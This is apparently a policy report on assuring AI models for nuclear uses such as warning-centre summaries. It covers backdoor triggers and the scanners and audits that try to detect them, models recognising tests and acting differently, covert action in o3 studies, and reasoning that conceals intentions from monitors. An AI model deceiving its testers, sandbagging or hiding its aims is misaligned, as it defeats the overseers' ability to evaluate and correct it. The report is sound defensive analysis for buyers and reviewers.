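The warning centre could test whether the model does its job by giving it old sensor reports whose causes are known and counting the summaries that leave out something important. The plutonium laboratory could compare the model's suggestions with measurements the model was never given.

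Tests for dangerous knowledge show whether a model's users could get weapon-building help that they could not easily find elsewhere. This matters most for a public chatbot and less for a model on a closed computer whose users already have clearance, though a physicist cleared for one weapon programme may have no right to see information about another.

A model behaves as authorised if it keeps to its permitted data, tools and tasks and reports honestly, whether or not anyone is watching. A model with a secret loyalty could easily pass the other tests by writing excellent summaries and refusing every request for a bomb design, yet still play down one country's missiles when an accurate report mattered.

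### NNSA's tests for dangerous knowledge

The best-documented government tests concern dangerous knowledge. In April 2024, NNSA specialists began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet (trying to make it misbehave) in a top secret environment to learn whether people could use it to help develop nuclear weapons. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so outsiders cannot tell how well either model did.

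After a year of this work, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon. NNSA had written the list at a classification level that it could share. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a filter that later became part of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that in a preliminary test the classifier caught 94.8% of weapons queries, flagged no harmless ones, and was right 96.2% of the time. The test used more than 300 invented prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that by August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier on a limited amount of Claude traffic.

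Real conversations were harder to classify than invented ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about those events. Anthropic cleared these with a second tool that reviews several flagged conversations together.

This is useful work that a company could not have done alone, because the government knows which facts are dangerous and cannot publish them. But it doesn't show whether Claude behaves as authorised, so it doesn't give an agency grounds for using Claude in nuclear command. The classifier looks for conversations on a dangerous subject, so it would not flag a summary that left out a radar track. The red team was looking for users who might misuse the model, not for a backdoor that would make the model act against its users.

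### What a run of clean tests supports

Suppose that a model fails on any one trial with probability p, and that testers run n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the warning centre's 1,000 events a day.

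| Trials without a failure | Time to collect at 1,000 a day | Upper bound on the failure rate | Errors the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7 hours | 1 in 100 | 10 a day |
| 10,000 | 10 days | 3 in 10,000 | One every 3 days |
| 182,500 | 6 months | 1.6 in 100,000 | One every 2 months |
| 3 billion | 8,200 years | 1 in a billion | One every 2,700 years |

A model that completes ten thousand test runs without an error could still make one every three days or so. The last row uses the limit that weapon designers apply to premature detonation in normal conditions. They meet it by calculating how their hardware will fail rather than by running billions of trials. Nobody can yet do such a calculation for a language model.

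Two papers from 1993 made the same point about ordinary software. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody could test a program for long enough to show the very low failure rates that aircraft controls need. Running several separately written programs together did not solve the problem, because showing that they failed independently would also take too long.

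Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated what someone with no other evidence should expect from a program that has run for a time t without failing. The chance that it runs for a further time s without failing is about

t/(t + s),

which is one half when s equals t. After six clean months, then, the warning centre would have only an even chance of another six. By that time the supplier would also have delivered a new version, and the count would have to start again.

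One failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n. If testers repair the model after a failure, they also have to restart the count, because the earlier trials were of a different model.

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. If testers reword each of 100 old reports 100 times, they have 10,000 trials but may have learned little more than the 100 originals could show. The published figures for Anthropic's classifier illustrate both the small numbers and the problem of resemblance. If a share h of the test prompts were about weapons, the classifier's only errors were the 5.2% of those that it missed, so

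0.052h = 0.038, and h ≈ 0.73.

In a set of 300, that leaves about 80 harmless prompts. Even with no false alarms among those 80, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 4%. That bound applied only to prompts like the invented ones, which the news from the Middle East did not resemble.

This problem is worse for the warning centre. Its logs contain no attacks, so it can test the model's summaries of an attack only with exercises.

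### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

Suppose that an attacker has chosen four words from a vocabulary of 50,000 as the trigger. The number of possible triggers is

50,000^4 ≈ 6 × 10^18.

At 1,000 prompts a second, testers would need about 200 million years to try every possible four-word phrase. If they tested 10,000 random phrases, the chance of including the one that triggers the failure would be less than two in a thousand trillion. A clean result would still be a fair estimate of how often the model fails on ordinary inputs, but not on inputs that an attacker chooses.

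Real triggers are often less exact than this. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial or garbled versions of a trigger often work too, and that in some models a single token is enough. If any one of the four words were enough, testers could try the whole vocabulary in 50 seconds. If they needed a particular pair, the search would take about a month. The calculation therefore overstates the difficulty of finding many backdoors, especially crude ones.

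Even if testers triggered the bad behaviour, they would still have to recognise it, which is easy when the output is gibberish but hard when it is a slightly misleading summary. If the trigger is a topic, a date or a combination of circumstances, they also have no list of candidates to test.

### Detecting backdoors

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to detect a backdoor without guessing the trigger. Microsoft's scanner works because poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. It first gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then picks out recurring phrases. It tests each phrase in a prompt, checking whether the model focuses on it almost regardless of the surrounding text and whether the answers become unusually predictable. The scanner then produces a ranked list of likely triggers.

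The scanner needs access to the model's weights, and Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. When the backdoor made models write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models. Misleading summaries would also vary, so the scanner may miss some backdoors that produce them.

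The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran the largest programme on this problem, TrojAI, which started in 2020. Competing teams wrote detectors, which testers ran on models the teams had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the results. Some detectors looked for statistical oddities in the weights, which was fast but became less effective as models grew. Others worked backwards from the model's behaviour to reconstruct the trigger, which took far more computing but worked better on large models.

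The testers scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Perfect detection scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. In one round with language models, where every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, the best detectors from four teams scored 1. The testers then ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the scores varied widely, with the lowest at about 0.5. In an earlier round with question-answering models, less reliable backdoors had made little difference to detection. An attacker who needed a backdoor to work only occasionally might choose a less reliable one to avoid detection.

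TrojAI also found "natural Trojans", false shortcuts that a clean model learns from its data, such as associating cows with grass. These can set off a detector, and attackers can exploit them. Whether a fault was planted or learned naturally may matter more to the warning centre's investigators than to its officers, since a model that misreads certain reports is unfit for the job either way.

The programme did not cover reasoning models, agents or models with more than 7 billion weights. Reese and colleagues call today's large language models a security crisis and say that completely removing a known backdoor is an unsolved problem. If a scan finds a convincing trigger, the buyer should replace the model, because nobody could show that a repair had worked.

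Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried a method that requires no assumptions about the trigger or the hidden behaviour. They took a public model that they believed to be clean and trained it to reproduce a suspect model's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They used on the order of 10,000 ordinary prompts, which were very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learned the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. Prompts on which the two models still differed sharply were worth examining.

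One suspect model responded with a quotation from Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models differed, and scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how near the top it put the relevant groups. The ranking for the Harry Potter model scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. The ranking for a model with a fixed trigger phrase scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The researchers found that an attacker who knew about the method could not evade it without weakening the backdoor.

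The method produces a list to investigate, which does not settle whether the model is poisoned. It works only if the test prompts include some near the trigger. The researchers added a few groups of such prompts by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. That assumption is harder to accept at a warning centre, where the trigger might be a rare combination of sensor readings. The comparison model must also be clean, so it cannot share a poisoned parent with the model being tested.

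An attacker can poison a model without a trigger, so that it inserts certain content into every answer on one kind of task. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, looked for this kind of poisoning by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model. They ran both on prompts from 141 tasks and picked the three tasks on which the models' next-token probabilities differed most. They then searched the fine-tuned model's answers for recurring phrases that the base model never used. On 216 poisoned models, the method worked better when the poison worked more reliably, and it raised few false alarms on clean models. A published scanner that reconstructs triggers flagged none of 18 such poisoned models.

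The warning centre could use this method on a contractor's fine-tuned model, because the method needs only the two models' outputs and token probabilities. But it searches for added content, so it would not detect that a model had learned to leave out one country's launches.

| Method | Access needed | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | 36 of 41 poisoned models | None in 13 clean models |
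| Best TrojAI detectors (Reese and colleagues) | Weights, and usually other models to learn from | Perfect on strong backdoors in one round, near guessing at worst on weak ones | A persistent problem, partly because of natural Trojans |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Weights, a clean comparison model and prompts near the trigger | Relevant prompts ranked well above chance | No yes-or-no verdict to count |
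| Comparison with the base model (Sun and colleagues) | Outputs and token probabilities from both models | Better when the poison works more reliably | Few on clean models |

Other methods are more useful once investigators have a suspicion. One is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. TrojAI's probes scored 0.998 on average when the malicious response came straight after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with a harmless backdoor that made them continue English text in French or German. Internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but switching those features off did not always stop the behaviour. An investigator could therefore find where a model detects a trigger without finding what controls its response.

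Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), most of them at Norway's defence research establishment, found and removed a backdoor in a small network that detects computer intrusions. Their method, described in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, needed data in which about 1% of the samples contained the trigger. A buyer testing a new model would not have such data, though an agency investigating an incident might find some in its logs. The researchers also cite a theoretical argument that nobody can guarantee that a model is free of backdoors.

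A reviewer can estimate how much a clean scan should change their mind. Suppose that they put the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 100 before the scan. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41 poisoned models, or about 12%. If it never flagged clean models, the chance of a backdoor after a clean result would be

(0.01 × 0.12) / (0.01 × 0.12 + 0.99) ≈ 0.0012,

or about 1 in 800. That is a real improvement, but it applies only if the feared backdoor is like the ones in the scanner's tests. Against a kind that the scanner cannot detect, the chance stays at 1 in 100.

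The buyer should interpret an alarm with the same care, because thirteen clean models are too few to rule out a 5% false-alarm rate. At that rate, and with the same starting estimate, a flagged model would have only about a 15% chance of being poisoned. The buyer should therefore test the suspected trigger on the model before accusing the supplier.

### Auditing for hidden aims

Scanners look for a particular kind of fault, while an auditor investigates a model more freely. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in 2025 by Anthropic researchers led by Samuel Marks, tested whether people could find a hidden aim this way. One group trained a model to exploit errors in the programs that score answers during training, and to keep that aim secret. Four other teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The team that could only question it failed, and the three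 that also had its weights and training data succeeded.

The result is encouraging, but the auditors knew there was something to find. The exercise also covered only one model with one hidden aim, and nobody could repeat it with the same people once they knew the answer.

Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents, which can start afresh on each attempt. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the hidden aim 13% of the time and tended to fix on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Both rates may overstate the agents' ability, because the developers had used the same exercise while building them. Another agent, which held hundreds of probing conversations, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many transcripts to pick them out.

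*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) broadened the test to 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, including secret loyalty, and was trained to be less likely to admit to it. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58% with the best tool, which used another model to generate many varied openings for the tested model to continue.

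Tools that read the model's internals did worse. They helped with some models, particularly those that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but one tool reduced the success rate to 22.3%. In several cases a tool produced good evidence, but the agent failed to use it or drew the wrong conclusion.

The two sets of results seem to conflict on whether a buyer should insist on access to the weights. In the 2025 exercise, the agents depended on tools that read the model's internals and on a search of its training data. *AuditBench* did not give its agent the training data, and its agent was a small, inexpensive model. I tentatively conclude from these few experiments that a buyer should put at least as much effort into the training data as into the weights.

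Every model in *AuditBench* had a hidden behavior, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often audits raise false alarms. An agent that makes ten guesses per run would presumably still make ten guesses about a model with nothing hidden. Audits also often miss hidden behaviors. If a tool succeeds 58% of the time, an audit that finds nothing should reduce a reviewer's suspicion by only about half.

### Models that recognise a test

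Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make it behave differently in tests than in real use. Help Net Security compares the problem to malware that stays inactive in a security laboratory and acts only when it reaches a real target. A model can behave this way without a hidden plan if training has taught it to be more careful with prompts that look like tests.

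Models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On the scale used for TrojAI's detectors, where guessing scores 0.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gives evidence that this recognition changes behaviour. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a set of principles against covert action, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. Across a wide range of tests, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test.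 Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased the model's awareness of being tested and more common when they reduced it.

The training may still have worked. But the researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising that it was being tested, so the 0.4% is not a reliable estimate of the rate in actual use. Los Alamos announced o3 for Venado, but the researchers did not test the laboratory's version or any nuclear task.

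Evaluation awareness also weakens the rule of three. Suppose that a model misbehaves only when it does not suspect a test, and that it recognises a share a of the tests. Only the remaining trials are informative, so the upper bound on its failure rate in service becomes

3 / (n(1 − a)).

If the model recognises 90% of 10,000 tests as tests, only the other 1,000 clean runs count as evidence, and the bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, the tests give no bound.

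The warning centre could reduce this problem by running the model on live reports for several months while officers work without its summaries. The model would receive the same inputs as in service, with little to indicate that nobody was relying on its output. This would not work for a crisis, because nearly every attack report the model has processed came from an exercise or from fiction, so it might treat a real one as another test.

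### Monitoring written reasoning

A reasoning model writes out steps before it answers, and a person or a second model can check those steps for signs of trouble. This is one of the few ways to learn why a model did something. If a model's summary left out a radar track, the reasoning might show whether the model overlooked the track, judged it irrelevant or decided to conceal it.

However, the written steps are not a complete record of the calculation that produces the answer. Haselhorst and colleagues cite work in which a model reading the reasoning could flag a stated intention to cheat on a task, but they also cite a study in which such monitoring did not reliably catch sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). In 2026 OpenAI said that its model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

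That statement applies to more than one kind of test. The OpenAI and Apollo researchers learned about o3's awareness of tests largely from what it wrote in its reasoning. If a later model's reasoning is less informative, it may contain fewer remarks about being tested even though the model is just as aware, so a drop in such remarks would not be a reason for confidence.

A buyer should ask the developer how often its monitor catches planted misbehaviour in the exact version on offer, and how often it raises false alarms. Figures for an earlier version are a poor substitute, because a model can quickly become harder or easier to monitor. The buyer should also ask whether the developer rewarded the model for reasoning that looked harmless, because such rewards can teach a model to leave its intentions out of its reasoning while still acting on them.

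Physicists on the plutonium study have time to read the reasoning behind a surprising suggestion and compare it with the measurements, but officers at the warning centre do not. An automatic monitor could read the reasoning for them and hold back a suspicious summary. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this kind of live safeguard because it may never be possible to be certain that a model is clean. The monitor's alarms would be useful, but the absence of an alarm would be only weak evidence that nothing was wrong, so the officers would still need the original reports on the other screen.

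## Making and renewing the case for access

A monitor that has raised no alarms, a clean scan and a valid signature are all evidence about the warning centre's model, but someone still has to decide whether that evidence is sufficient for the model's intended use. In other dangerous industries, engineers make that decision with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Operators of British nuclear plants have to write one, which the industry calls a safety case. British offshore oil platforms have needed one since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire of 1988.

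### Claims, argument and evidence

An assurance case starts with one broad claim, such as that this model is acceptable for summarising sensor reports at this centre, and divides it into narrower claims until each is small enough to support with evidence. The argument is the reasoning that connects the claims and evidence. A matching hash, for instance, is evidence for the narrow claim that the weights on the centre's computer are the ones the developer shipped. Supporting the broad claim also requires a claim about what happened before shipping.

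Laying the reasoning out like this makes gaps easier to see. A reviewer might find 200 pages of test results supporting the claim about ordinary days but no evidence for the claim about a crisis.

Suppose that the broad claim holds only if all the narrow ones do, and that the reviewer puts the chance that claim i is false at d_i. Then

max d_i ≤ P(at least one claim is false) ≤ Σ d_i,

whether or not the claims are independent. With five claims and a 5% doubt about each, the doubt about the whole case lies between 5% and 25%. If the doubt about one claim is 50%, the doubt about the whole case is at least 50%, however much testing supports the other four. These percentages are rough judgements, but they show where to spend effort. The organisation should work on the weakest claim, or change the use so that the case no longer needs it.

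People can also use an assurance case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that those involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Officials could easily make the same mistake about an AI model after six months without incident at a warning centre. One remedy is to pay a second team to argue against access using the same records, and to leave the decision to an official who belongs to neither team.

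### Limits that make up for weak evidence

An organisation can strengthen its case by learning more about the model or by relying on it for less. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) points out that some of the risks are inherent in machine learning, so more study will not settle every doubt. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* recommends that US research on high-consequence uses prioritise fail-safe protocols and approaches with low technical risk.

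The value of a limit can be large. After 10,000 clean trials, the warning centre could put an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the rate of faulty summaries. With 365,000 events a year, that still allows about 110 faulty summaries. If people or other software catch a share c of them, the number that get through is

365,000 × 0.0003 × (1 − c).

Catching 20% of failures leaves 88 a year, while catching 99% leaves about one. To demonstrate the lower figure by testing alone, the centre would need a million trials without a failure, equivalent to about 1,000 days of events.

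Isolation from outside networks mainly supports claims about secrecy, and does much less against a trigger that arrives in legitimate data.

Read-only access, if the computer's permissions enforce it, keeps an error inside the model's own output, so the original data remain available for comparison.

Each test result applies to one combination of weights, standing instructions, filters and tools. If the organisation freezes all of them, old results still describe the system in use. Known faults also remain, so someone has to keep a list of them and decide when they justify a change.

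A different kind of system, such as a short rule-following program, can serve as a limited check. It can confirm that every radar track appears in a summary, but not that the summary gives the right track enough emphasis.

Human review is the most flexible limit, but automation bias makes it the easiest to overrate. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wants decision-makers to have tools for assessing the AI's conclusions, but they also need time to do so. If the AI writes one summary per event for 1,000 events a day, and an officer needs two minutes to read the reports behind each summary, checking them all takes 33 hours of work a day. At least two officers would have to be on duty around the clock doing nothing else. The centre would then gain little from the summaries, but without those officers it would be relying on others to guess which summaries are wrong.

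Disagreeing with the model also has to be safe for the officer who does it. If officers suffer more for wrongly overriding the model than for wrongly following it, most will learn to follow it.

Finally, c falls when officers are busy, and an attacker who chose a trigger that appears in a crisis would be relying on that drop. The centre should therefore measure how many planted errors its officers catch during its hardest exercises and include that figure in the case.

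### The two cases, claim by claim

The table applies this to the two hypothetical uses.

| Claim | Plutonium-ageing research | Warning-centre summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The weights are the ones the supplier delivered | Strong, from hashes and signatures | Strong, from hashes and signatures |
| The organisation knows the model's lineage and who adapted it | Good, if the developer names the parent models and the contractor documents its work | Good, but only if cleared reviewers see the full records |
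| Classified data reach only people entitled to them | Good against outsiders, weaker between programmes inside the laboratory | Good against outsiders |
| Routine errors are rare | Good, from tests on withheld measurements | Fair, from tests on past events |
| The model behaves in a crisis as it does in tests | Not needed | Unsupported |
| The model has no hidden behaviour | Unsupported, but little depends on it | Unsupported |
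| Someone will catch a serious error in time | Good, with one gap | Unsupported on a busy day |

The plutonium study has a sound case for access because it relies on a separate group's analysis instead of a claim about hidden behaviour that nobody can support. But that group starts from the raw measurements, and the model helps determine what those are by suggesting which experiments to run. If it steered physicists away from the samples that were ageing badly, both groups would analyse the same misleading measurements and agree. The laboratory should therefore keep a programme of measurements that people choose without the model.

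The other weakness is that the model could leak secrets within the laboratory. If the contractor fine-tuned it on classified data, the weights may hold some of those data, and the model could repeat them to a physicist who isn't authorized to see them. File permissions would not prevent this, because they only control which files a user can open. It would be safer to fine-tune only on material that every user may see, and to let the model look up the rest with the user's own permissions. The study should get access if those two changes are made, for as long as the laboratory pays for the second analysis.

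The warning centre should not show the model's summaries to its duty officers. Cleared reviewers, a rule-following check and months of trials would strengthen the centre's case, but three necessary claims would still lack support. The centre has no real attacks to test the model on, no scan can rule out a hidden behaviour whose form is unknown, and there are too few officers to read everything. Hiring enough officers would fix the third problem, but the centre would then hardly need the model.

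A supporter of the system could fairly object that it should be compared with the officers' present performance, not with perfection. Suppose that officers working alone miss something important in one event in 500, and that officers with summaries miss it in one in 5,000. Refusing the model would mean more than 650 extra misses a year. If a trial showed a gain of that size, ignoring it would be irresponsible. But the trial would have measured routine events, and the centre exists for rare ones. Tired officers also miss things more or less at random, whereas a fault in the model might cause a miss every time one country's missiles are involved.

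The centre could get much of the benefit by having the model read each day's records after the shift has ended and list events that officers may have misjudged. Nobody would act on the list within minutes, and analysts could check the original reports, so this use would need only intermediate assurance. The computer should withhold the output until the shift is over, because an officer in a crisis would be tempted to look.

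### Who can demand the evidence

The buyer has the most direct power because it can require the records in the contract. But a single laboratory or command may have little leverage over a company with many other customers, which is why Congress has begun to legislate.

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires. The framework covers weights, source code, and the data and methods used in development, according to *CMMC For AI?* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. It must address data poisoning, tampering and accidental exposure of data, with the strictest requirements for highly capable systems. The Pentagon must then add the framework to its procurement rules and to the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, its scheme for assessing contractors, after weighing the security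 benefits against the effect of slowing AI development.

Section 1513 is law, but it sets no deadline for the framework. It required only a plan with milestones and a status report to Congress by 16 June 2026. That date has passed, but a status report does not oblige a contractor to do anything. The certification scheme started with the defence act for fiscal year 2020, and the Pentagon did not finalise it until autumn 2025. An agency buying a model now should write its requirements into the contract rather than wait for the framework.

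A Senate bill would produce information sooner. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Kirsten Gillibrand (Democrat) put forward in October. The Pentagon would have 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more. Those companies would have to disclose who has access to their models' weights and training, any sabotage or unauthorised access, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would have to certify every 90 days that the information was still accurate and complete.

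They would also have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour within seven days of realising that it is material. OpenAI, for example, linked the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents on 20 July 2026. If that finding had started the seven-day period, the report would have been due on 27 July, two weeks after the attack ended. A company that was slow to judge an event material could report even later.

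These disclosures would help a reviewer answer several questions about insiders. But a small contractor that fine-tunes a model for one customer could fall below the $100 million threshold. The bill was still a proposal when Vincent wrote on 8 October. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The Senate committee's 2027 defence bill would create a repository of failures and near misses, and would require the Pentagon's operational test office to ensure that autonomous and AI systems work in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, so the office might struggle to do this well.

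The repository is not law either. The House passed its version of the defence bill in July, but the full Senate never passed the committee's version, and staff began reconciling the two in September, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators expected in early December to release a final text within days. Until they publish it, outsiders cannot tell whether it includes the repository.

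Congress can also ask companies directly. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. But in November President Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House of requests from Congress and to work with it on them, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*. The testing that the National Security Agency runs under an executive order of 2 June could also provide evidence, but the Broadband Breakfast report describes it as voluntary, so a buyer cannot count on a supplier taking part.

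Section 1513 and the Banks–Gillibrand bill concern the Pentagon's contractors. The weapons laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, so neither measure would by itself give Los Alamos a right to the records for the model on Venado. NNSA would have to negotiate with the model's developer for them, or persuade the Pentagon to share what the developer had disclosed to it.

### Secrecy on both sides

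If a developer hides how it trained a model, the government cannot judge the product. The government also loses the developer's warnings if it hides what the model is for. Suppose the developer knows that its model tends to drop details from the middle of very long inputs. This could be disastrous in a warning centre, but the developer has no reason to mention it if it thinks the customer is summarising meetings, where it would only be a nuisance.

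Classification makes an existing gap in knowledge worse. People who build frontier models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators and policymakers do not understand advanced AI, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. In *Two Black Boxes*, Murphy calls for shared literacy after taking a group of policy professionals to Silicon Valley.

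AI companies and nuclear security experts can do useful work together without exchanging secrets. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) describes meetings between the two groups in July and October 2025. The participants discussed how criminals might use AI to plan a theft of nuclear material or the sabotage of a plant, much of which they could do from public information. The meetings avoided weapon design. They also left out AI systems installed in nuclear facilities, so they did not address what a supplier and an operator should tell each other.

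Full openness would also be a mistake. An insider who knows that a particular copy of a model is going to a warning centre can target that copy instead of guessing. Keeping the customer secret therefore helps protect the model, but keeping the type of task secret adds little protection. The government could tell the developer that the model will summarise long, repetitive technical reports, that an omission is worse than a false alarm, and that users have little time, without naming the site or the sensors. It could also supply invented reports with the same structure for the developer to test on. NNSA did something comparable when it wrote its list of warning signs for Anthropic at a classification level it could share.

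In return, the developer would let a few cleared government reviewers see its training records. It would also want assurance that they would not pass its methods to a competitor, a reasonable concern when the same agency buys from several rivals. The government has a similar concern about its own data. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) notes that the 2027 defence bills include a proposal to stop vendors from using government data to train commercial models.

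If a developer will not show its records even to cleared people, it could seal them with a neutral custodian and give the buyer a hash of the sealed files. After an incident, an investigator could open the files and use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed them since they were sealed. Sealed records would help explain a failure but would not help anyone decide whether to grant access, so the arrangement suits the plutonium study but not the warning centre.

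### When to review the decision

An approval is only as current as its evidence, so the case should list in advance the changes that reopen it.

| Change | Evidence that may no longer apply | What to do before relying on the model again |
|---|---|---|
| New version from the supplier | Every test and scan of the old weights | Get the new training records, repeat the tests, and run both versions on the same past inputs |
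| Further training | Behaviour tests, including those on unrelated subjects | Have someone outside the contractor check the new data, then test widely |
| New data source | Tests on the old inputs, and judgements about who could place a trigger | Find out who can write to the source, and grade the use again |
| Incident, at this site or another customer's | Whichever claim the incident contradicts | Suspend the affected use, and check whether the models share a parent |
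| Change in staffing or deadlines | The claim that people will catch errors | Repeat the timed exercises |

The last of these is easy to miss because the model stays the same. For example, the laboratory wouldn't file a software change request if it cut its second analysis group from six people to one.

Approval should also expire on a fixed date, even if nothing has visibly changed. The people who want to keep the model then have to show that the case for access still holds, rather than leaving doubters to prove that it doesn't. Staff also have to practise working without the model, because a laboratory that can no longer write its own analysis code will struggle to refuse renewal even when the case is weak.

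Reviews of single models can miss a danger that spreads across many offices. Suppose that ten offices each have a sound case for using the same base model, and each relies on comparing its conclusions with the others'. Reviewing each case separately would not reveal that the comparison is worthless because they share a model. The fail-safe reviews proposed by the Nuclear Threat Initiative would address this. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of a country's nuclear weapons and related systems, meant to make accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use as unlikely as possible. US Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered such a review in 1990.

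The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every country with nuclear weapons to hold reviews that take AI into account. It argues that AI may undermine three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that people can adequately test and validate the technology. It also points out that AI works across nuclear systems rather than as a separate piece of hardware. A review team would therefore have to start by listing the models in use, including those in intelligence and cyber units that inform nuclear decisions, and trace each model's lineage to find any that were built from the same parent model.

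The team could then examine the three assumptions in turn by comparing what each model does in service with what its approval describes, watching officers in exercises where the model is set up to give wrong answers, and checking which approvals depend on a claim that no test supports. It would need nuclear operators and AI engineers with clearances. It would also need the authority to have a use suspended while it investigates, because a command that already depended on the model could ignore a team that could only advise. These details go beyond the published proposal, and a government could reasonably arrange them differently. The team's independence matters most, since the office that bought a model is badly placed to judge whether the purchase was a mistake.

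### What one nuclear state could show another

A rival's AI models matter to a state almost as much as its own, because a false alarm on either side could start a war. All five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty are considering AI for their nuclear operations, according to the European Leadership Network (2025). Each would like to know that the others' systems will not falsely report an attack, but none wants to reveal how its own warning system works.

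*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two established ways of checking on states' nuclear activities. The International Atomic Energy Agency tries to detect the diversion of civilian nuclear material in time, while in arms control, states check each other's compliance with agreed limits. Arms control can involve intrusive inspections, as under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, or remote sensors, as in the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban. The agency's checks and arms control both depend on things that are hard to duplicate or hide. A model's weights are a file, which people can copy, move and alter much more easily than plutonium. Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”. Bomba atomică nu este un model* also stresses this difference in its account of a Foreign Affairs essay.

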